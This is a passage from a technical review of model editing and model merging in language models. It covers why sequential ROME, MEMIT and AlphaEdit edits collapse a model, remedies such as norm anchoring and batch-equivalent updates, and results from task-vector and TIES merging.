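|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Noise of matching size | 0.6250 | 9.9 | 0.005 |
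| Strongest noise | 0.3725 | 26.0 | 0.088 |
| MEMIT, batches of 100 | 0.6050 | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Cautious LoRA, one edit at a time | 0.6275 | 29.0 | 0.107 |

MEMIT harmed the model's judgment of documents more than noise that had ruined its general knowledge, yet MEMIT barely lowered the model's MMLU score. The scores move in steps of 0.0025, which suggests a sample of 400 questions, so the model answered nine fewer correctly. The spread of $M$ on false passages also shrank by 38 percent, meaning the model treated different facts more alike. MEMIT made the model more likely to believe passages and LoRA made it less likely to, but the AURC rose by about the same amount in both cases.

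Anand then tested actual retrieval. Each question had one correct document, one outdated document and one written to mislead, mixed with 600 irrelevant documents shared by all questions. The search program picked three documents per question, and every version of the model received the same three. These were always the three conflicting documents, which makes the test much harder than ordinary use. Accuracy was 0.592 before editing, 0.454 after MEMIT and 0.471 after LoRA. Anand gives no retrieval score for a noise-damaged model, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to editing.

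The finding is new and rests on two families of models. In Mistral 7B, the rise in AURC under LoRA ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the same 1,000 edits. MEMIT ruined Mistral altogether, so the evidence that MEMIT can harm judgment while leaving general knowledge intact comes from Qwen alone. LoRA caused the same harm, so the problem doesn't seem specific to locate-and-edit methods and may come with any long series of small updates. The measurements are better at predicting which edited models will do badly with retrieved documents than which facts a model will get wrong. For MEMIT, the model's confidence before editing was a better guide to individual facts than these measurements.

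Anand's other result is more alarming because the usual editing scores missed the damage. Three of five pairings of method and model fell to about 0.25 on MMLU, the score expected from guessing: AlphaEdit on Qwen (0.2750), MEMIT on Mistral (0.2425) and a more aggressive form of LoRA on Mistral (0.2125). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and specificity looked normal. In other research, the edits themselves failed. *The Mirage of Model Editing* reports that fewer than 10 percent still worked after 1,000 edits.

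### Where each method fails

The table lists failure points from these studies and from recent tests of AlphaEdit. "Failure" means different things in different rows, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Model | Edits per batch | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | Llama 2 7B | 1 | Severe losses after 10 to 20 edits | *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* |
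| ROME | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | 1 | Collapse after 100 to 1,000 | Gupta and colleagues |
| ROME, MEMIT | Llama 2 7B | 1 | Collapse within a few hundred | Thede and colleagues |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 1 | Collapse after about 1,400 | Gupta and colleagues |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | MMLU nearly intact after 1,000 | Anand |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 100 | MMLU at chance after 1,000 | Anand |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B | 50 or 100 | MMLU at or near chance after 1,000 | Anand |
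| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | MMLU of 0.5750 after 1,000 | Anand |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 1 | No edits working by 2,000 | *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 100 | Stable to 3,000, worse after about 5,000 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 20 or 200 | No collapse after 10,000 | *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* |
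| AlphaEdit | Phi-2 | All at once | Edit success of 97% for 1,024 edits, 72% for 10,000 | *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* |

Batch size explains much of the disagreement about AlphaEdit. Making 2,000 edits in batches of 100, as in the original paper, changes the weights 20 times, while making them one at a time changes the weights 2,000 times. Results also depend on the model. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, 84 percent of edits worked after GPT-J had been given 10,000 single edits, although the share of questions about neighboring facts that it answered correctly fell from 14.3 to 3.6 percent. Suresh and Hariharan found that fewer than half of the edits to Phi-3 and Gemma 2 worked after 2,000, even in batches of 100.

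The order of the edits can matter nearly as much. When Anand made the same 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen in three different orders, the edited models scored 0.2450, 0.2750 and 0.5175 on MMLU. A study that uses only one order could therefore report either a ruined model or a somewhat weakened one.

Results also vary with the statistics that AlphaEdit uses to protect old knowledge. *Moir* (2026) found AlphaEdit stable on OLMo 2 and Llama 3. On Qwen3, arithmetic and programming scores fell to nearly zero when the statistics came from Wikipedia text, but stayed close to normal when they came from a different source. Anand also computed the statistics from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have contributed to the collapse on Qwen.

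Finally, researchers measure different things. Suresh and Hariharan report 99.8 percent efficacy for AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-3B after 2,000 edits, but they ran their general tests on other models. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict Anand's, because in Anand's experiments a ruined Qwen still had perfect edit success. In Suresh and Hariharan's general tests, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over 10,000 edits. The model also got worse at refusing unsafe requests while answering harmless ones.

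Suresh and Hariharan's efficacy scores are harder to interpret. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored between 48 and 49 percent, about what a coin toss would give. After 10,000, GPT-J was back at 98 percent and Llama 3 8B was at 69 percent. They leave open whether GPT-J really recovered or the evaluation went wrong, so 5,000 edits is at best a rough estimate of where AlphaEdit begins to fail.

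## Why do repeated edits break a model, and can this be prevented?

The experiments with repeated edits produced two kinds of failure. In some cases, a single edit ruined a healthy model, largely because of a bug in ROME's code that researchers have fixed. In others, the damage built up over hundreds or thousands of edits. This gradual damage has several causes, and the newest methods can delay it for tens of thousands of edits.

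### A bug in ROME

ROME's formula uses a single key $k^*$, averaged over several random beginnings. In 2024, two papers, *The Fall of ROME* and *Rebuilding ROME*, reported that the public code did something slightly different. It used the averaged key $\bar{k}$ in some places and, in others, the key $k_b$ that the subject produces in the bare edit prompt, with no extra text before it:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk_b)\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^T}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^T k_b}$$

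Usually the two keys are similar and the mix-up does no harm. But a GPT model's vectors for the first token of a text differ greatly from those for later tokens. When the subject is a single word at the start of the prompt, such as "France", $k_b$ can be nearly at right angles to $C^{-1}\bar{k}$. The denominator is then close to zero, so the change to the matrix is far too large. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, $\bar{k} = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $k_b = (0.6, -0.75)$. The denominator should be 1, but the code computes $0.48 - 0.45 = 0.03$ and makes a change about 33 times too large.

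The faulty edit still passes its own test, because the new matrix returns exactly $v^*$ for $k_b$. Efficacy scores therefore gave no warning.

An ordinary source-code patch fixed this by making ROME use the averaged key throughout. *The Fall of ROME* also adds some text before the prompt when testing these edits, because a first word with nothing before it doesn't produce the key under which the edit is stored. The patch prevented the sudden collapses but not the gradual ones, and the revised ROME that Thede and colleagues tested still failed.

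### Weights that keep growing

Gradual failure often goes along with growth in the edited matrices. The usual measure of a matrix's size is its norm $\|W\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain the growth as a feedback loop. They start from ROME's update in its simplest form, with $C$ equal to the identity. If edit number $n$ replaces the old value $v_{old} = W_{n-1}k$ with $v_{new}$, then

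$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{new}\|^2 - \|v_{old}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The matrix grows only if the new value is longer than the old one. In the earlier example with two-number keys, moving the tower to Rome replaced $(7, 0)$ with $(0, 7)$, which is equally long, so the sum of squares stayed at 50. A new value of $(0, 14)$ would have raised it to 197.

In real models, the new value tends to be longer than the old one. Liu and colleagues found that the squared lengths of both rise roughly in proportion to $\|W\|^2$, with the new value's growing faster. Each edit therefore enlarges the matrix by a roughly constant percentage, so its norm grows exponentially. With MEMIT, the norms in Llama 3 and GPT-J closely followed an exponential curve, and editing success fell as the norms rose.

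That correlation doesn't prove that growth causes collapse, but their remedy tests whether it does. Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS) rescales each new value to a fixed length $\tau$, the typical length of new values in the unedited model:

$$v_{new} \leftarrow \frac{\tau}{\|v_{new}\|}\,v_{new}$$

NAS leaves the direction of the value unchanged, and single edits worked about as well as before. In a long series of single CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT lasted about 1,500 edits with NAS instead of 400, and AlphaEdit, which had collapsed after about 4,000, completed all 20,877. Scores on most general language tests also stayed stable, although the model became noticeably worse at recognizing paraphrases. Growth in the weights is therefore a cause of collapse, but probably not the only one, because MEMIT still failed fairly early with NAS.

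### Damage in particular directions

The norm measures only total size. In the two-number example it did not change at all, yet the Louvre all but moved to Rome along with the tower. A more detailed description splits the matrix into singular directions:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i q_i^T$$

The input directions $q_i$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions $p_i$. The matrix turns an input along $q_i$ into an output along $p_i$ and multiplies its length by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The dominant directions are those with the largest singular values. The original matrix in the example has one dominant direction, with a singular value of 7.07 and an output that stands for Paris. After the edit, the dominant direction has a singular value of 7, but its output stands for Rome.

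Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that a model's general abilities depend closely on the dominant directions of its original weight matrices, which are very sensitive to disturbance. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions while editing success and general performance declined. Their method, REVIVE, removes the parts of each update that would interfere with these directions. They report that it preserved general abilities substantially better in sequences of up to 20,000 edits.

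*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* provides separate evidence that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Its method, GEDIT, protects the directions in which the keys from ordinary text vary most. During parts of the tests, GEDIT disturbed the layer's outputs for old keys more in total than a rival method did, but its specificity was higher throughout. When the same protection was added to AlphaEdit, 77.8 percent of edits worked after 10,000 single edits to Llama 3, compared with none for the standard version.

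AlphaEdit protects old knowledge only approximately, and *BetaEdit* (2026) points out that some of it remains unprotected. Over thousands of edits, the resulting damage can become serious.

### Making single edits add up to a batch

MEMIT does far less damage to a model when it makes 10,000 edits in one batch than when it makes them one by one. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference is avoidable, because it derives a rule for single edits that leads to the same matrix as the batch.

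For each edit, let $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$ be the change in output that the edit requires, measured in the original matrix $W_0$. The batch solution for the first $j$ edits changes the matrix by $\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}$, where

$$A_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j} k_ik_i^T + \lambda_2K_0K_0^T, \qquad B_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j} r_ik_i^T$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative importance of new and old facts, and $K_0$ contains the old keys. The next edit adds one term to each sum. Because $B_j = \Delta_jA_j$, the new solution must satisfy

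$$\Delta_{j+1}A_{j+1} = \Delta_j\left(A_{j+1} - \lambda_1k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T\right) + \lambda_1r_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $A_{j+1}$ gives the update rule:

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \lambda_1\left(r_{j+1} - \Delta_jk_{j+1}\right)k_{j+1}^TA_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The term $\Delta_jk_{j+1}$ is what the earlier edits already contribute for the new key, so the rule adds only what is missing. Engineers have long used the same procedure, called recursive least squares, to update estimates as new data come in. Since $A$ and $B$ are sums, the order of the edits doesn't affect the result, apart from rounding, whereas it made a large difference in Anand's tests of AlphaEdit.

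Liu and colleagues compare this rule with the two usual kinds of sequential editing. The original MEMIT ignores earlier edits. AlphaEdit and similar methods include the earlier keys in $A$, but in Liu and colleagues' analysis they add the full $r$ each time, without subtracting what is already there. The upper bounds on the norm after $t$ edits differ accordingly:

| Treatment of earlier edits | Upper bound on the norm |
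|---|---|
| Ignored | $\|W_0\| + \dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{min}}}\,t$ |
| Used as a constraint | $\|W_0\| + \dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1 + \log t)$ |
| Batch solution reproduced | $\|W_0\| + \dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ |

$C_r$ and $C_k$ are the maximum lengths of $r$ and the keys. $\lambda_{min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^T$, and $\alpha$ measures how much the keys vary in the direction where they vary least.

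An extreme case shows how much these methods differ. Suppose that the matrix is a single number, every key is 1, every edit requires the same change $r$, and the old knowledge counts as much as one edit. After 100 edits, the total change is $50r$ for a method that ignores earlier edits, about $4.2r$ for one that uses them as a constraint, and $0.99r$ for the batch-equivalent rule. After 10,000 edits, the totals are $5{,}000r$, $8.8r$ and almost exactly $r$.

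The bounds depend on keys and required changes staying below a fixed length, and on the keys varying in every direction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition may fail when a model is close to collapse. The proofs for the last two bounds apply the second condition to the keys of the edits themselves, but 10,000 edits cannot span all 14,336 dimensions of a key in Llama 3 8B. The theory therefore explains why the methods rank as they do, but it doesn't guarantee how a particular model will behave.

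To match the batch exactly, the editor must take keys and required changes from the original model and edit each layer independently. MEMIT's usual procedure doesn't meet the second requirement because it updates layers one after another. Liu and colleagues also tested their rule with this procedure. In the better of two versions, 93.8 percent of 10,000 CounterFact edits worked, compared with 92.1 percent for the real batch.

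Rounding errors can also make edits fail. The fastest implementation, which updates the inverse of $A$ step by step, took 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama 3, compared with 15 to 28 hours for the other methods tested. But in Qwen3-8B, rounding errors accumulated in this version until only 81.2 percent of the edits worked. Recomputing the whole change from the two sums at each step raised this to 91.3 percent, the same as for the batch.

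Qwen3-8B kept most of its general abilities. Its MMLU score was 72.5 percent after 1,000 edits and 70.5 after 10,000, and its scores on three other language tests changed by at most three points. The norm of the most affected layer still rose from 170 to 212 over the same period, though the growth slowed. With earlier methods, Liu and colleagues found that norms grew explosively and language ability failed at the same time, in one case after about 6,000 edits. They also tested four filters, not including REVIVE, that trim each update after another method has computed it. These delayed AlphaEdit's collapse by only a few hundred edits.

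Facts that change more than once remain a difficulty. If someone edits the tower's location to Rome and later to Berlin, the batch problem contains two targets for practically the same key. Least squares then gives a value about halfway between them, unless the editor removes the Rome edit from both sums. A source-code patch would overwrite the old entry.

### Lifelong normalization

The longest editing sequences come from methods with another safeguard. *UltraEdit* (2025) works from the gradient, as MEND does, but doesn't need trained auxiliary networks or a marked subject. For each edit, it joins the layer's input and the gradient at the layer's output into one vector $z$ and standardizes each component:

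$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. UltraEdit updates them after each step without storing the earlier edits. It then computes the weight change by least squares, with a penalty on large changes.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call this step lifelong normalization and suggest why it works. The gradients for different edits share a common part, which would accumulate over thousands of edits if every update included it. Subtracting the mean removes most of this part, leaving the updates for unrelated edits nearly at right angles to each other. The sum of 10,000 equal-sized changes at right angles is only 100 times as large as one change, compared with 10,000 times if they all point in the same direction.

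The explanation also predicts that early edits should help later ones by improving the estimates of $m$ and $s$. Ma and colleagues confirmed this on Llama 3, where the second half of an editing sequence worked better after the first half than without it. Their proofs assume that all edits come from the same distribution and that the gradients change less and less as editing continues. The proofs bound the expected size of each update rather than the size of the total change.

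Ma and colleagues also improved UltraEdit. Their version, StableEdit, makes some practice edits first to get good estimates, and its normalization also takes account of correlations between components of the gradient. They applied both methods to 500,000 real changes from the dataset that Thede and colleagues had built:

| Model | Efficacy: unedited, UltraEdit, StableEdit | Specificity: unedited, UltraEdit, StableEdit |
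|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.1, 71.8, 74.5 | 41.6, 55.4, 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.9, 69.0, 72.4 | 38.9, 52.3, 53.8 |
| GPT-J | 30.0, 66.5, 71.5 | 32.6, 47.9, 52.8 |

This result is remarkable because ROME and MEMIT fail within a few hundred updates on the same kind of data. However, the two methods that achieved it made 100 edits at a time, so they changed the weights 5,000 times, half as often as in Liu and colleagues' series of 10,000 single edits. The unedited models in Thede and colleagues' study got far fewer of these questions right, so the efficacy scores probably include credit for partly correct answers. Specificity rose above its original level, probably because the models had learned the dataset's answer format.

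Results on CounterFact are much worse. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used UltraEdit to make all 20,877 edits to Llama 3 one at a time, and efficacy was only 60.1 percent, when guessing would score about 50 percent.

When Ma and colleagues removed the normalization from StableEdit, its edits to Mistral failed to take effect. After about 20,000 edits, efficacy was 39.13 percent, compared with 78.90 percent with normalization and 39.14 percent for unedited Mistral. The other scores were also almost exactly at their original levels. Ma and colleagues describe this result as a dramatic collapse, but it shows only that StableEdit needs normalization to make its updates large enough. It isn't evidence that normalization prevents a model from breaking.

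### Specificity in models that survive

After 10,000 single CounterFact edits with the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, Qwen3-8B had a specificity of 8.8 percent. This can't be compared directly with the usual scores of 60 to 90 percent, because it comes from a stricter test, in which the model's first choice must be the answer listed in the dataset.

Liu, Liu and colleagues give no score for unedited Qwen3-8B, but other unedited models score low on this kind of test. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* reports 10.6 percent for GPT-2 XL and 14.3 percent for GPT-J. For Llama 3, the best indication of the unedited score is 21.6 percent, from two methods that leave the original weights alone. Most of the gap between 8.8 and 100 percent is therefore not damage from editing. Editing did do some damage, because Qwen3-8B scored 11.3 percent after 1,000 edits and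 lost about a fifth of its correct answers over the next 9,000.

The table compares methods that kept models working through long series of single CounterFact edits. The first three rows use the usual specificity test, and the last two use the strict one.

| Method | Model | Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity, unedited → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS | Llama 3 8B | 20,877 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 89.8 → 60.4 |
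| NAS | GPT-J | 20,877 | 98.7 | 90.7 | 83.7 → 60.8 |
| NAS | Qwen2.5-7B | 20,877 | 90.4 | 55.1 | 86.2 → 73.2 |
| Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 92.5 | 71.4 | about 21.6 → 20.8 |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | unknown → 8.8 |

With NAS, Llama 3 still wrote fluently and gave nearly all the new answers, but its specificity fell by 29 points, to not far above chance. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit seems to have done much better at 10,000 edits. Its strict score stayed near 21 percent, but this means only that the number of correct answers hardly changed. The model may have lost some of its original correct answers and gained others.

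Edits also often fail on paraphrases. After 10,000 edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to only 49.0 percent of the reworded prompts, and a real batch edit gave the same score. By design, a batch-equivalent method can't do better than the batch it reproduces, apart from small numerical differences. Accumulated damage explains little of this weakness, because the score was only 54.4 percent after 1,000 edits, when the model still worked well.

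Preventing collapse is therefore a separate problem from making a fix that is both local and general. A method can limit how far the weights drift without changing what each edit stores, which is still one value under a key for the subject. The two goals can also conflict. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* sorted 10,000 CounterFact edits by how easily they changed the layer's output. The edits with the smallest effect on the output often failed but did little harm to neighboring facts, while those with the largest effect usually worked but did the most harm.

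## Can separately made weight changes be combined?

Suppose two programmers each take a copy of the travel program. One changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and the other changes the Louvre's location to Berlin. Git, the tool most programmers use to combine copies, compares both with the version they started from. If the changes are in separate parts of the file, Git keeps both. If both programmers changed the same line, Git reports a conflict and a person has to resolve it.

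Adding two weight changes involves no such check. Each change is a matrix of numbers, and the sum of two matrices is always another matrix, whether or not both edits still work.

### Adding two edits

Batch editing avoids the problem by solving for all the edits at once, and batch-equivalent rules avoid it when edits arrive one at a time. But when two people edit separate copies of a model, each computes a change without accounting for the other's.

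Let the tower's key be $k_1$ and the Louvre's $k_2$, both of length 1, with an overlap of $k_1 \cdot k_2 = 0.3$. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the changes in output that the two edits require. ROME's update is then simply $r_1k_1^T$ for the tower and $r_2k_2^T$ for the Louvre. With both added to $W$, the tower's key returns

$$(W + r_1k_1^T + r_2k_2^T)\,k_1 = v_1^* + 0.3\,r_2$$

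This is the intended value plus 0.3 of the change meant for the Louvre. Suppose the three numbers in a value stand for Paris, Rome and Berlin, and both landmarks start at $(7, 0, 0)$. The tower should end up at $(0, 7, 0)$ but gets $(-2.1, 7, 2.1)$. Rome still has the highest number, so this disturbance does no harm. But if four landmarks with the same overlap were moved to Berlin in this way, Berlin's number would reach 8.4, which is higher than Rome's 7.

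If the second person edits the model that the first person has already edited, the Louvre's value is exactly right. The value for the tower, which was edited first, is then off by $0.3\,r_2 - 0.09\,r_1$.

Solving for both edits together removes the error entirely:

$$\Delta = \frac{(r_1 - 0.3\,r_2)\,k_1^T + (r_2 - 0.3\,r_1)\,k_2^T}{1 - 0.3^2}$$

This change gives both keys their intended values. A joint solution exists whenever the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. However, the joint change gets larger as the keys become more alike, and larger changes disturb other facts more. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equally long and at right angles, the joint change is 5 percent larger than the simple sum for an overlap of 0.3 and seven times as large for an overlap of 0.99.

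### Two facts about one subject

The overlap is greatest when both edits concern the same subject. In the travel program, the tower's city and height would be two separate fields. In ROME and MEMIT, the key represents only the subject, so both edits have practically the same key. No matrix can return two different values for one key, so MEMIT again produces roughly their average. With ten edits to one subject, each gets only about a tenth of its intended change.

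CounterFact hardly tests edits that share a subject, because it has only 1.1 edits per subject on average. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced S2RKE, a benchmark with 22,064 edits for 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. The paper tested six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a relative of MEMIT) did much worse when all the edits shared a subject than when each edit had its own. Fine-tuning, MEND and a knowledge-neuron method were barely affected, though they were less effective in general.

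Duan and colleagues found that the first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was not. In a further test on GPT-J, the keys of two edits to one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1. Neighborhood scores and perplexity did not get worse as the number of edits per subject rose, so these usual checks for damage would not reveal the problem.

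Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured how quickly edits to one subject start to conflict. They took 100 facts with different relations and assigned them either to 100 different people or all to one "John Smith". With John Smith, MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply in a batch of just two edits and was below 50 percent for ten. Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, searches for a single value that makes all of the subject's new answers likely at once. The success rates for batches of 100, in percent, were:

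| Model | MEMIT, 100 people | MEMIT, one person | MEMIT-Merge, one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 31 | 67 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 38 | 71 |

According to the paper's abstract, MEMIT-Merge has a success rate above 90 percent, but that figure can apply only to smaller batches. A single value can apparently hold several facts about a person but not a hundred. MEMIT-Merge also needs all the edit requests in advance, so it can't repair the sum of two weight changes already computed by different people.

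### How much facts overlap

When two edits are to different subjects, the damage depends on what share of each edit leaks to the other. Hu and colleagues measured these shares for every pair among 128 CounterFact facts that all of their models completed correctly.

In the first layer, the twentieth-largest share fell with model size, from 0.61 in GPT-2 Small to 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.35 in GPT-2 Large. The Pythia and Llama 2 families showed the same trend, but Llama 2 models had more overlap than some smaller models from the other two families. Later layers had more overlap than earlier ones.

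A few pairs had shares close to 1 even in larger models. In GPT-J's first layer, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a share of 1.00, as did Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model binds closely related facts together, so that an edit to Mayakovsky's native language in this layer would also change Bukovsky's. A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair probably end in the same token. GPT-J's first MLP layer receives only the current token's vector, before attention has added anything from earlier tokens, so names with the same last token have identical keys there whatever they refer to. ROME edits a later layer, where attention may already have added information that distinguishes such names.

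Hu and colleagues also argue that overlap makes lossless editing impossible. After $n$ ROME edits, the output for an old key $k_j$ has changed by

$$W_nk_j - W_0k_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,(v_i - W_{i-1}k_i)$$

where $p(k_i, k_j)$ is the share that leaks from edit $i$. The term in parentheses is never zero, since otherwise there would be nothing to edit. To leave every old fact undisturbed whatever the edits, every share must therefore be zero, which would require all the keys to be at right angles after whitening. Superposition makes this impossible.

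The conclusion is a little too strong, because the formula describes ROME edits made one after another. Edits computed jointly can be exact even when their keys overlap, as long as the keys are linearly independent. But a key in GPT-J has 16,384 components, so at most 16,384 keys can be linearly independent, and the model stores far more facts than that. Lossless editing in one layer is therefore impossible once the keys to protect span the whole space, but moderate overlap doesn't rule it out.

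### Merging whole models

Developers also combine models that they have fine-tuned separately. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, describe what fine-tuning changed by a *task vector*, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. To combine several tasks, they add the task vectors to the original model:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{merged} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_i \tau_i$$

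Here $\theta_0$ contains the original weights, $\theta_i$ the weights after fine-tuning on task $i$, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor chosen on held-out examples. The experiments used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and eight tasks such as recognizing cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Merging two tasks preserved 98.9 percent of the specialized models' accuracy on average, and merging all eight preserved 91.2 percent. Most of the task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. The main exceptions were vectors for similar tasks, such as two that involved reading digits.

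Adding or averaging can cancel changes that matter. If one model raises a weight and another lowers it, the merged weight may end up close to where it started. To deal with this, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep only the largest changes (the top 20 percent, for example) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the increases and the decreases across all models, and choose the direction with the larger total.
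3. Merge: average only the changes in the chosen direction.

Suppose three models change the same weight by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01. Their simple average is about 0.10. TIES drops 0.01 as too small, chooses the positive direction, and so keeps 0.5 and discards −0.2. This is much like a merge tool that resolves every conflict automatically without running the program.

Yadav and colleagues merged seven versions of T5-large, a Google language model, each fine-tuned for a different language task. The separate models scored an average of 88.8 percent on their own tasks. The merged model scored 59.6 percent when the weights were simply averaged, 73.3 percent with task arithmetic and 76.9 percent with TIES. With two tasks, task arithmetic and TIES lost almost nothing, but every method got worse as the number of tasks grew.

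In a different setup with 11 tasks, taking the signs from a model trained on all the tasks together raised the score of TIES from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. Most of the loss in that setup therefore came from choosing the wrong signs, but finding the right ones required the joint training that merging is supposed to make unnecessary.

### When merging works

Models usually have to start from the same original weights to merge well, and fine-tuning them with similar settings helps. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists these conditions but says the theory behind them is still incomplete for models with billions of weights.

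Results are less encouraging when the models come from unrelated projects. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) covers six merging methods and four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, each with 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions. The researchers merged between 2 and 12 versions at a time and tested the results on 16 standard benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the oldest of the six methods, reliably produced a model better than the base model and every version that went into it, and the average gain was generally below 1 percent. TIES stayed close to the base model, partly because the researchers used a setting that applied only a tenth of its combined change.

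This is a harder goal than keeping the skills each version already had. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested the easier goal in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* and still found large losses. They randomly formed 25 groups of eight fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. In two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30 percent of its original score after merging. Only one group stayed within 10 percent of the original scores on all tasks.

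Accuracy fell much more on some tasks than on others. When Cao and colleagues averaged eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy in judging whether film reviews were positive fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 percent. On WNLI, a small two-choice test of what pronouns refer to, it fell from 78.9 to 19.7 percent, far below random guessing. Four other merging methods also did badly on WNLI. Statistical tests confirmed that the loss depended mainly on the task and hardly on the merging method.

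Cao and colleagues also compared ways to predict these failures. Differences between the models' hidden states correlated strongly with the loss, while measures of conflict between the weight changes, including opposite signs and the angle between task vectors, had almost no correlation with it. The two-edit example suggests why the angle can be a poor predictor. The dot product of the changes $r_1k_1^T$ and $r_2k_2^T$ is $(r_1 \cdot r_2)(k_1 \cdot k_2)$, which is zero if $r_1$ and $r_2$ are at right angles, even if the keys are identical and the edits completely disrupt each other.

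Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They derive a minimum error of

$$\Delta^2\,\frac{d}{2(d+1)}$$

for hidden states of $d$ dimensions, where $\Delta$ here stands for the largest distance between the models' hidden states. For large $d$, this is about $\Delta^2/2$. But with two models, the point halfway between their states is at a squared distance of only $\Delta^2/4$ from each. The formula makes more sense as a worst case, in which many models' states are all equally far apart.

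Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Mergeability* that success depended on both the method and the other tasks in the merge, so they disagree that the method hardly matters. The five most useful predictors of success for one method overlapped by only 64 percent on average with those for another. The most consistent predictor was whether the tasks' gradients pointed in similar directions.

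In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) point to the base model's knowledge as a dominant factor: models merge better if developers fine-tuned them on material that the base model already knew well. If this also holds for factual corrections, patches would be harder to combine, because a correction is by definition something that the model didn't know.

Merging more models also brings diminishing returns. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the improvement in predicting text comes from the first few models, and that the gains shrink roughly as $1/k$ for $k$ models.

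### Editing, compressing and unlearning

Besides editing facts in a deployed model, developers may compress it to make it cheaper to run. They do this by pruning, which sets some weights to zero, or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They may also use unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous or unwanted knowledge. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues tested 417 combinations of editing, compression and unlearning in *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024).

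The researchers applied each pair of changes in both orders and measured the difference. The table gives edit success in Llama 3 8B, calculated from their results for the better and the worse order. The edits came from zsRE in batches of 50. Pruning removed a quarter of the weights, and quantization reduced each weight from 16 bits to 4.

| Combined with | Fine-tuning: better, worse order | MEMIT: better, worse order | LoRA: better, worse order |
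|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning (Wanda) | 99, 96 | 95, 71 | 95, 87 |
| Pruning (SparseGPT) | 99, 96 | 91, 87 | 86, 85 |
| Quantization (AWQ) | 99, 95 | 93, 92 | 100, 92 |
| Quantization (GPTQ) | 79, 43 | 84, 81 | 58, 21 |
| Unlearning (gradient difference) | 99, 32 | 93, 53 | 100, 44 |
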